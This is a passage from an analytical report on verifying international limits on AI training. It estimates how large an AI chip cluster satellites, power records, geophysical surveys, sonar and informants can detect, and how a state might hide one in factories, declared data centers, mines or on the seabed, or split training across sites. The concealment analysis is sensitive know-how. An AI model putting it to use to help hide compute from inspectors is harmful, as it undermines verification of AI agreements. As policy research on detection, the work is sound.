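That contrast may be weaker than it sounds. Only about 3% of the smaller commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower, but that is still roughly 175,000 buildings, since the country has about 5.9 million commercial buildings and nearly all are small. An analyst therefore has to judge whether the towers are too big for the building, which takes a high-resolution image. The towers may not be very big either, since each tower at Google's Omaha site can shed about 30 MW of heat. An owner willing to pay for more electricity could also use six ordinary air-cooled chillers instead of towers.

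Manufacturers' standard designs for a cluster of 1,000 H100e have no cooling towers. One or two air-cooled chillers are enough. These look like long boxes on the roof or beside the building, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same machines. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings, or about 175,000.

A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The manufacturer Vertiv sells such a container with two to six cooling units, which release heat through outdoor condensers like those of ordinary air conditioners. About 2.5 million American commercial buildings, or 43%, have packaged air conditioning of this kind.

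Koopmanschap and Barten say less about the equipment at 100,000 H100e. A building scaled up in proportion would cover 20,000 square metres, and cooling towers are common on buildings that large, so a tower alone would be weak evidence of a cluster. But cooling for 100 MW would still be far more than almost any office, hospital or shopping centre needs.

| Cluster | Usual outdoor cooling | Similar-looking sites | If the owner isn't hiding it | If the owner is hiding it |
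|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Many towers or dozens of chillers | Very large factories, other data centers | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 H100e | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Factories, other data centers | Mostly detectable | Nobody can rule it out |
| 1,000 H100e | One or two air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
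| 100 H100e | A few air-conditioning condensers | Millions of ordinary buildings | No distinctive sign outside | No distinctive sign outside |

The last two columns combine all the methods considered, but most of the other methods also get worse as clusters shrink. Drones take sharper pictures, but the equipment in them still looks ordinary. A smaller cluster is harder to pick out in electricity records because more sites draw a similar amount of power. A smaller site also employs fewer people and attracts less attention, so there are fewer documents and potential informants.

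Intercepting internet traffic doesn't help much in finding clusters of any size. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. Downloads of training data, software updates and saved copies of the model cross the public network, but they are modest and irregular. An owner could eliminate them by disconnecting the cluster from the internet.

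The judgement that 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide seems reasonable, and at least one detailed study of an unusual method supports it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that a cluster of this size is technically feasible under the sea, but only for a state willing to accept a large increase in cost and delay.

Other researchers give different lower limits because they have different tasks in mind. Epoch AI's limit is on finding leads in documents. It told 404 Media that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state trying to hide its chips could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 chips each.

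### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The 10 MW figure comes from the *Data Center Classifier*, a program that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. Joshua Clymer published it in 2025 on the code-sharing site GitHub. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

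They don't report how many facilities above 10 MW were in the sample, how Clymer chose the images, or how many ordinary buildings the classifier wrongly flagged. Without the first number, a perfect score is hard to interpret. If a classifier finds all *n* facilities in a test, the lowest true detection rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

lowest detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)

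| Facilities in the test, all found | Lowest consistent detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

A classifier that misses a quarter of facilities could therefore still get a perfect score on ten of them. If a state hid four clusters, such a classifier would have a 70% chance of missing at least one.

The four misses are also weak evidence about smaller sites. A classifier could find up to 53% of small clusters and still have a one in twenty chance of missing four in a row. The misses do make it unlikely that this classifier would find most small clusters.

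The test also does not show where detection starts to fail. The classifier missed every facility below 10 MW in the sample, but the largest of those was 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. It could even be above 10 MW if the smallest facility the classifier found was much larger than that.

The classifier's false positive rate would determine whether the method could be used for a search. If inspectors could visit 100 innocent buildings in a country with as many commercial buildings as the United States, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one building in 59,000. To show that level of accuracy with 95% confidence, a researcher would have to test it on about 177,000 ordinary buildings without a false positive. Excluding the smallest buildings first would lower the required accuracy, but it would still be very high.

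A search would also need detailed pictures of the whole country. A building of 2,000 square metres covers only 20 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, too few to show its cooling equipment. At the commercial price of about $15 per square kilometre, one set of detailed pictures of China would cost about $144 million. A large government could afford that, so checking the flagged buildings would probably be harder than buying the pictures.

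Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Both points are fair, but a government checking a rival needs evidence that detection is reliable, which is a much stronger claim than that it is possible.

### How large a cluster a big training run needs

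Whether it matters that satellites miss a 5 MW cluster depends on what its owner could train there. The amount of training a cluster can do is

training compute = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run sustains. At 35% utilization and 8-bit precision, 10,000 H100e running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would do

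10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size would take about 84,000 H100e for 100 days. A cluster of that many H100s would need roughly 100 MW, well above the satellite limit.

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes a real site of about this size in Virginia. The site belongs to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. It has an estimated 88,000 H100e, 82 MW of IT power and a cost of $3.1 billion. It could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about 95 days.

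The result of 84,000 depends heavily on the assumptions. An owner who trained at 16-bit precision on H100s would need twice as many. If the run could take a year, about 23,000 H100e would be enough. With Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, that cluster would draw between 6.5 and 11.5 MW, close to the size at which satellite detection becomes doubtful.

Grok 4 is no longer a good guide to the largest runs. If leading runs kept growing fivefold a year, one in mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 100 days on 420,000 H100e. A cluster near the satellite limit could repeat a past leading run much more easily than match a current one. That would be reassuring if only the most advanced model were dangerous, but much less so if a model of Grok 4's size, trained with better methods, were dangerous too.

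### Which proposed limits a small cluster could break

The draft treaty's limit is 10²⁴ operations, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre put the limit at 10²⁷. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, puts it at 10²⁵, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten include in their comparison. The table shows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach these limits at 35% utilization.

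| Cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 4 hours | 1.7 days | 167 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 40 hours | 17 days | 4.6 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 17 days | 167 days | 46 years |
| 100 H100e | 167 days | 4.6 years | 458 years |

Satellites can do little to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A shipping container of chips could exceed it in less than six months, and a cluster that looks like a hotel from above could do so in 17 days. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is not much easier to enforce, since a 1 MW cluster of H100s could exceed it in less than six months.

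Only the limit of 10²⁷ roughly matches what satellites might detect, and even that depends on which chips the cluster uses. A 10 MW cluster of H100s would take 4.6 years to reach that limit, long enough for a whistleblower or a suspicious neighbour to expose it. With Vera Rubin chips, a 10 MW cluster would take only 1.3 to 2.3 years.

Some of the proposals also have rules for much smaller amounts of computing. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s, and also of any training run above 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, could do that run in about ten days. The draft would also prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to improve a model after its main training, which the same two servers could do in about three and a half months. No satellite could find two servers, so enforcing these rules would have to rely on tracking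 the chips.

Limits on computing speed are easier to check from outside because they apply to a cluster's size, not to what it has done. Miotti and colleagues propose a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is only about 5 MW of H100s, so satellites might well miss a cluster that breaks it. But if the limit refers to peak speed, a cluster exactly at the limit would need nine years to reach 10²⁷ operations at 35% utilization. A hidden cluster could therefore exceed the limit several times over and still be years away from completing the prohibited training run.

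Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows about 50,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁷ operations in 11 months. But a cluster that broke the limit would need about 50 MW with H100s, so it would be easier to see. Both proposals would also require licences for much slower clusters, starting at about 50 H100s under Miotti and colleagues' proposal and 500 under Aguirre's. Those rules couldn't be checked by satellite.

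Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days could do about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Such a scheme could help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but would not cover most of the clusters that could break a limit of 10²⁴.

### Newer chips and better algorithms

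*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, 10 MW would supply about ten times as much computing after five years. A method that could only find sites of 10 MW or more would then miss clusters with about ten times the computing power of those it misses today.

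Epoch AI's projections for Google's Omaha site imply almost the same rate, though they aren't independent confirmation. Computing per megawatt there would rise from about 840 H100e in September 2026 to 2,290 in the third quarter of 2028, growing by a factor of 1.65 a year.

By the manufacturers' figures, a cluster of Vera Rubin chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s needs only 3 to 5 MW. That is in or near the gap between 3.2 and 10 MW in Clymer's test. So the claim that satellites can find a cluster of this size may be true for H100s but not for the newest chips.

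Better algorithms have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If this continued and chips also improved by 1.6 times a year, a model that needed 84,000 H100e and 84 MW in 2025 would fit into 10 MW about 17 months later. The confidence interval gives a range of one to two years.

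These trends may help a hidden project less than an open one. Its staff might lose access to new research, especially if an agreement restricted publication. And if governments tracked all new chips, a hidden cluster would have to keep using the chips it had when the agreement began. Better algorithms would still make those old chips more useful, so a cluster too small to be dangerous at first might become dangerous without any visible change.

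Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that governments might slow this process by banning some kinds of research, but they don't estimate how much time that would gain. A ban would probably be even harder to check than a limit on clusters, since a researcher can develop an algorithm with very little equipment.

### Training spread over several sites

An owner can also avoid building a large cluster by dividing one training run among several small ones. Ordinary training requires extremely fast connections because the machines constantly exchange results, but low-communication methods reduce this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine the changes to their copies and continue training from the result.

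Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a well-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. In their experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, with no loss in model quality. The models were very small by current standards.

A rough calculation shows why this could work for larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns, takes up about 8 × 10¹² bits at 8 bits per parameter. A connection of 100 gigabits a second would send that in 80 seconds. Training would be far too slow if the chips had to wait that long after every step, but if the sites exchanged results once an hour, the chips would lose only about 2% of their time.

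Each site needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model and the records that training requires, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. In practice the number of H100s would be higher, but still far below 5,000.

Public experiments in distributed training are much smaller than leading training runs. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers across three continents. The chips spent 83% of the time computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations. In 2025 the company released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that it improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This kind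 of training is easier to spread across distant sites, because most of the chips only generate attempts at the tasks and need a new copy of the model occasionally.

The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, described it in 2026 as the largest training run of this collaborative, global kind. They trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

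6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, and less than half of the strictest treaty limit. But the participants were volunteers with ordinary internet connections, who could join and leave at any time. These experiments probably underestimate what a government could do, because it could use identical chips and private fibre-optic cables. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers at once, though it did not publish how much efficiency it lost.

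A moderate loss of efficiency would matter less to a hidden project than to a company. Splitting 84,000 H100e into clusters of 5,000 would take 17 sites, or 21 if the split wasted a fifth of the computing. Scher and Thiergart point out that many existing data centers have enough power to host such clusters, so the owner might not need new buildings.

More sites do mean more chances of discovery. If each of the 17 sites had an independent 5% chance of being found, the chance that somebody would find at least one would be

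1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%

If a single 84 MW site had a 90% chance of being found, splitting it would reduce the risk as long as each small site had less than about a 13% chance. The real chances are unknown, and those of the small sites wouldn't be independent. A disguise that worked at one site would probably work at the others, but an investigator who found one might trace the rest through shared suppliers, staff or cables.

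Staff may be the biggest problem for an owner who splits a cluster to hide it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Seventeen sites would probably need more guards, technicians and managers than one, even if each employee knew less about the project. Splitting a cluster therefore hinders detection by satellite much more than detection through human sources.

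### The number of missing chips

If owners can split a training run among small sites, the size of the largest hidden cluster matters less than the total number of hidden chips. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of data centers. Knowing that 2,000 chips are missing gives an analyst a useful upper limit on what their owner can do, wherever the chips are, while finding no data center above 10 MW does not.

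Chip tracking would also make the search for hidden clusters easier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The hidden stock could no longer grow, but that search would still have to be thorough.

The size of that stock is very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million missing chips, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its *Introducing Plan A* estimates that under a proposed deal, the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centers and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help them find the rest.

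If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, that would be about 300,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and one owner controlled them all, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in 56 days. In clusters of 5,000, they would fill 60 sites. Even the optimistic estimate therefore leaves enough chips to exceed every training limit in the proposals. However, many of the missing chips would probably be broken or scattered among unconnected owners.

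## How a cluster could be concealed, and what concealment costs

Chips that governments fail to count still need power and cooling before their owner can use them. Researchers have considered whether an owner could hide them in ordinary industrial buildings, in data centers declared for another purpose, underground or on the seabed. Converting an existing building is probably the cheapest option and leaves the least for an outsider to find.

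*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay from the project behind the 98.5% estimate, gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing. That would be about 100,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The essay also gives its author's estimate of around a 20% risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, in the first ten years. Both figures are forecasters' judgements.

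Nobody has publicly tested detection by hiding an AI cluster and asking others to find it. The evidence consists of engineering calculations, expert opinion and experience with data centers whose owners weren't hiding them. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of verification methods but say they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

### Factories and declared data centers

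An existing factory has a large building, a grid connection and often some cooling equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a September 2026 paper by James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser, compares the seabed with hiding places on land and rates ordinary industrial buildings as the easiest. Converting one leaves few traces of construction, and staff coming and going would not seem strange.

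Disguising a cluster as another business doesn't reduce its power use or heat, so the disguise is convincing only if that kind of business would use about as much power and give off about as much heat. A chemical works can have a few extra cooling towers without looking odd, unlike a warehouse with dozens of chillers.

A cover business also creates a new sign, because it ought to be making something. If a smelter uses 14 megawatt-hours for each tonne of aluminium, a steady 100 MW should produce

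100 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 14 MWh per tonne ≈ 62,600 tonnes a year

At 30 tonnes a truck, that is nearly six truckloads a day. An analyst who knew the smelter's power use could notice that it shipped no metal. This check is much weaker if the smelter keeps working and diverts only a small share of its power to chips.

A declared data center is a better disguise than a factory, since people expect it to be full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW. According to a 2024 figure that Scher and Thiergart cite, more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but many ordinary data centers could still contain some undeclared AI chips.

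The owner of a declared 100 MW data center could replace a tenth of its ordinary servers with AI chips. The 10 MW those servers used could run at least 10,000 H100e. The building, its cooling equipment and its electricity bill would all stay the same.

Finding these chips requires access to the building or its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes security cameras, documents from equipment suppliers, and checks for hidden rooms in AI data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's actual power use with what its declared chips should draw. They warn that this is difficult at sites that mix old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers. If inspectors could predict the load of the 100 MW site only to within 10%, the hidden chips' power use would fall within the margin of error.

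Governments would probably resist inspections of data centers that run classified networks. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities. A state that meant to cheat would ignore a recommendation, but an agreement could make it binding. Any AI chips at a military site would then be a violation, whatever they were computing.

### Mines and tunnels

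Several companies openly run data centers underground. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes Pionen, a data center that the internet company Bahnhof operates in a former bunker in Stockholm. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* names another, Iron Mountain's WPA-1, in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania.

Pionen is small, with backup generators that reportedly supply about 1.5 MW. The Lefdal data center, in a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast, shows that much larger sites are possible. Its operator advertises room for more than 200 MW, which is the planned maximum rather than the current load and would be enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The site is cooled with water from the fjord.

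Underground data centers may also become more common, which would make a secret one look less suspicious. Miller reports that drone strikes on several Amazon cloud (AWS) sites have renewed interest in building underground, though he calls it expensive. According to domain-b's *Hardened compute*, some new projects reuse old bunkers and others are purpose-built.

Putting a cluster underground hides its halls and can hide its generators and cooling equipment, but the owner still has to bring in electricity and get rid of the heat. Digging a new tunnel also produces a lot of broken rock, known as spoil.

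Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100e needs 20,000 square metres of halls 6 metres high, and that access tunnels and equipment rooms double the volume:

20,000 m² × 6 m × 2 = 240,000 m³ of solid rock

Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock, so the spoil would fill about 360,000 cubic metres. A heap 10 metres high would cover 3.6 hectares, or 360 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The rock would weigh about 650,000 tonnes, which would fill 59 30-tonne trucks every day for a year.

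So much digging would stand out on an empty hillside but not at a working mine, where a large operator can move as much rock in a few days. An old mine with enough space might need hardly any new excavation. Newer chips also need smaller halls. About 157 Vera Rubin racks match the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s, so electrical and cooling equipment would take up most of the underground space.

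Heat is harder to deal with, because rock conducts it poorly. If the tunnel walls were kept 20°C warmer than the rock was before the cluster started, each square metre of wall would absorb only about 5 W after a year, so absorbing 100 MW would take about 20 square kilometres of wall. Nearly all the heat therefore has to leave in air or water.

Removing all 100 MW of heat with air would take 7,500 cubic metres of air a second. At 10 metres a second, that flow needs about 750 square metres of outlets, equal to fifteen shafts 8 metres across, and the same area of intakes for fresh air. Ventilation on that scale would look unusual even at a large mine. A high-resolution thermal image might also show the warm outlets.

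Water carries the same heat in a much smaller volume:

flow = 100 million W ÷ (4.18 million J per m³ per °C × 10°C) ≈ 2.4 m³ a second

A single large pipe can carry this much. The heat then enters a river, a lake or the sea, and is harder to detect the more water there is. It would warm a river flowing at 24 cubic metres a second by about 1°C.

The cluster also needs either a power line or its own generators, and generators that burn fuel need air, exhaust outlets and deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They conclude that a state could feasibly generate hundreds of megawatts in secret, though not easily. Naval reactors show that reactors of the right size exist and fit into small spaces. They are weaker evidence that a state could hide one on land, because a reactor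 gives off about twice as much waste heat as it produces electricity, and the site would have to remove that heat as well as the cluster's.

### Detecting underground sites

Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. They caution that these methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground projects. Most of these methods also work only near the site.

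Seismometers, which record ground vibrations, can detect large blasts from many kilometres away, but mines and quarries blast routinely, so blasting is weak evidence of a secret tunnel. Once a cluster is running, its compressors and fans produce much weaker vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten regard seismic sensing as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than to search for one, because the sensors have to be close by. They consider it particularly useful for underground sites, where cameras can't help, but note that an owner could defeat it by damping the vibrations.

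A large cavity also weakens gravity slightly at the surface, because air has replaced rock. For a compact cavity,

reduction in gravity = G × mass of missing rock ÷ depth²

where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. If all 240,000 cubic metres of rock came from one cavity 100 metres down, gravity directly above it would fall by about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared, or less than half a millionth of its normal value. Surveyors' instruments can measure changes fifty times smaller. At a depth of 300 metres, though, the change would be only a ninth as large, and long, narrow tunnels would produce a weaker signal than a compact cavity. Natural variations in the rock can look similar.

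A gravity survey suits an inspector who can walk over a suspected site. Gravity satellites cannot replace it because they cannot resolve features smaller than about 100 km.

Analysts can compare radar satellite passes to detect ground movements of a few millimetres, and sinking sometimes reveals tunnelling through soft ground. A tunnel in strong rock may cause no measurable sinking, and the ground above old mines sinks even without new tunnelling. To use most of these methods on a rival's territory, a state needs a suspected location and either permission to visit or a way to place sensors there secretly.

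### Under water

An underwater data center consists of sealed containers of servers on the seabed, connected to shore by a cable that carries power and data. The surrounding water removes the heat, so the site needs no chillers or cooling towers. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could use one to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100s and how others might find it.

Existing underwater projects are far smaller. In the second phase of Project Natick, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The capsule drew 240 kW and contained no GPUs. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft attributed this to the nitrogen inside the capsule and to having no people there to bump into things. It formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan and an only partly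 submerged one near Shanghai, which was drawing 2.3 MW in May 2026.

Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW with their servers and switches, and allow up to 200 MW for newer, denser hardware. That load would fill 625 to 833 Natick capsules. They assume 75 to 100 larger pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Nobody has independently verified a fully submerged pod that large.

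Power and cooling would be manageable. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and cooling used only 3% of the power in Natick's first phase. Networking is harder, because the chips need hundreds of switches and very short connections. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 metres, and the usual optical cables reach about 50 metres. A cluster of 100 pods spaced 30 metres apart would be nearly 300 metres across even if arranged in a compact square, so many connections would need longer-range equipment. The authors think a determined state could solve this.

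They consider maintenance the main obstacle to running a cluster underwater. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land can reseat a loose connector or clean an optical fibre within minutes, but they would have to raise a sealed underwater pod first. The company Subsea Cloud says it can retrieve its pods in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

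The Llama 3 figures may make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Meta reported that only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work, because software could usually restart the job without the faulty machine. Technicians still had to repair broken machines later. If every interruption had permanently disabled one eight-GPU server, the run would have lost about 20% of its chips in 54 days. The real loss would be smaller, since software caused some interruptions and restarting a server often fixes the fault. A state could therefore install spare chips and accept a gradual loss of chips, though Teague and colleagues expect the cost of this to be severe too.

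That choice also affects detection. The paper predicts that repair ships will make the site visible throughout its life, but a cluster with enough spares could go much longer between repair visits.

#### Heat and sound in the water

Teague and colleagues find that a running underwater cluster would usually warm the sea surface too little for a satellite to notice. They estimate the warming as

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × depth of mixing)

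A cluster 300 metres wide releasing 150 MW into very calm fresh water would warm the water by about 0.7°C if the heat mixed through 35 metres of depth. In summer, a warm upper layer can confine the heat to 10 metres, which would raise the warming to about 2.4°C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3–0.5°C even in relatively stable waters, so only warming well above this would stand out. Most coastal currents are fast enough to keep the warming from a cluster below this natural variation.

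Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km. That plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity, so it releases roughly 60 to 80 times as much waste heat as the cluster would, and discharges it at the surface. SatVu's sharper images don't solve the problem either, because its HotSat-2 satellite lacks the two long-wave infrared channels needed to measure sea temperatures accurately.

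Sound is a little more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which is 100 Hz in Europe and China. The authors estimate the cluster's sound level at 127–147 decibels one metre away, on the scale used under water. For comparison, they put an offshore wind turbine at about 156. The sound that reaches a sensor is roughly

received level = source level − 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

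With a detection limit of 75 decibels, the formula gives a range of 3 to 60 km. The authors consider 5 to 20 km more realistic, because shallow water absorbs more sound over long distances than the formula accounts for.

A state's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so a foreign sensor would usually have to be inside those waters to hear an underwater data center there. The US Navy's submarine-tracking network can detect faint sounds from hundreds of kilometres away, but it relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound unusually well, and existing underwater data centers are in only about 35 metres of water.

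Even a clear recording wouldn't identify a data center, because ships, wind farms, oil platforms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. Underwater drones with sonar could map a few hectares of seabed in a small number of passes and show the pods directly. An alert state could detect the drones, so Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to permit such searches explicitly. They add that a refusal would be suspicious. But some refusals would be innocent, because states also have submarines and cables to protect.

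#### Ships and shipyards

The cluster would be much easier to notice during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the paper assumes that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make suitable pressure vessels. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables a cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that stop broadcasting.

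This list is short enough to watch continuously, which is unusual among methods for finding AI clusters. But Teague and colleagues acknowledge that a cable laid before monitoring began, or one that looked like ordinary commercial work, would not stand out. Pods with the same internal pressure as the surrounding water might also not need such specialised shipyards.

Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater clusters are possible but much less likely than underground or disguised ones. Sites on land may be easier to find once they are running, but a state can build them with less unusual activity and repair them normally. The paper's detection figures are all rough calculations, and many of its facts about existing projects come from vendors or the press. It compares underwater sites with those on land in a few paragraphs of reasoning, without similar calculations for tunnels or factories.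 Its conclusion is still convincing, because an underwater cluster is harder to build and maintain than one in a converted building.

| Hiding place | Signs it removes | Signs that remain | Signs it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | New building; often a new grid connection | Power use, heat, chip and cooling purchases | Too little output for the power it uses |
| Declared data center | Almost everything visible outside | Chip purchases, staff, unexplained power use inside the site | None outside |
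| Mine or tunnel | Halls; often generators and coolers | Power supply, heat outlets, entrances, purchases | Spoil, vibration, a cavity |
| Seabed | Buildings, chillers and most surface heat | Power from shore, chip purchases | Pods, cable ships, underwater hum, repair visits |

### Sites built before anyone looked

Most of the stronger evidence about a large site appears during construction, when its foundations are visible and trucks are removing spoil from any tunnels. If a state finishes building before others start looking, they have to find the site from the much weaker signs of its operation.

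Old satellite pictures reduce this advantage. Landsat's archive goes back to 1972 and Sentinel-2's to 2015, so analysts can often check when a building or spoil heap appeared. The Federation of American Scientists analyst used archived pictures to reconstruct the work at Khazna's site in Ajman. But the free archives are too coarse to show most equipment, and sharper pictures exist only for places and dates that somebody chose to photograph.

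Even archived images can fail to reveal a cluster in a converted building. If a factory has stood in the same place since 1995 and its owner replaces the machines inside with chips, an analyst comparing old and new images may see only some new cooling units, or no change at all if the factory already had enough cooling. The best evidence would then come from purchases, staff or an inspection.

The drawback of starting early is that the cluster has to keep using chips the state bought before governments began tracking them. Teague and colleagues estimate that a new generation of GPUs comes out every 12 to 18 months. A hidden cluster could miss two or three generations in four years, though this would matter less if the agreement also stopped everyone else from using the newer chips.

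A hidden cluster's software need not fall behind in the same way. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* favours an agreement under which developers publish almost all their training code and algorithms. It accepts that secret projects could then use the published methods, and estimates that in total about 38% of progress in AI capabilities would leak to them in usable form, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. An agreement that makes research more open could therefore make a small hidden cluster more dangerous.

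### Money, delay and people

Cost is unlikely to stop a government from hiding a cluster of this size. At an assumed price of $1,000 per cubic metre, excavating 240,000 cubic metres of rock would cost $240 million, about 8% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for CoreWeave's slightly smaller cluster in Virginia. Power, cooling and security would add more. Teague and colleagues give no price for an underwater cluster, but think marine work such as laying cables and lowering pods is probably the largest extra cost. A converted factory could be cheaper than a new data center, since the building and grid connection already exist.

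Delay seems a more serious drawback for new underground and underwater sites. Moving the excavated rock and soil alone could take a year, and nobody can install the chips until the halls are ready. An underwater project would need a shipyard to make dozens of pods, which nobody has yet mass-produced. Meanwhile, rivals' training runs would keep growing. Conversions are much faster, which is another reason to expect them.

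Concealment can also make a cluster less efficient. Pumping heat a long way uses electricity, and an owner who avoids repair visits needs spare chips. Few states would choose the seabed for its cooling advantage alone when sites on land can also use cold water.

The number of people who know about the cluster may be the hardest cost to control. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance a year of revealing it, independently of the others:

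chance of a leak = 1 − 0.999^(people × years)

If each person who knows about a cluster has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret each year, the chance of a leak within five years is 22% with 50 people and 92% with 500. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the risks are not really independent, since a government that keeps one employee quiet through loyalty or fear probably keeps others quiet too. Even so, a small conversion is easier to keep secret than a large construction project because fewer people know about it.

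Many of the workers on a tunnel or a cable ship would not need to know its purpose. They can believe they are working on a metro line or a wind farm, and foreign intelligence services would have to connect what each group saw. The technicians who install thousands of AI chips, and the researchers who train models on them, are much harder to mislead. Researchers who work elsewhere may not know where the chips are, but they still know that a large cluster exists.

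## What the search for secret nuclear plants shows

The best real evidence on how outsiders find hidden industrial sites comes from governments' decades of searching for each other's secret nuclear plants. Governments seem to have identified the best-known plants between one and six years after construction began, usually because a person or a purchase led them to the right place. Most of those plants used far less electricity than a large AI cluster, which made them harder to find, but fewer innocent sites looked like them.

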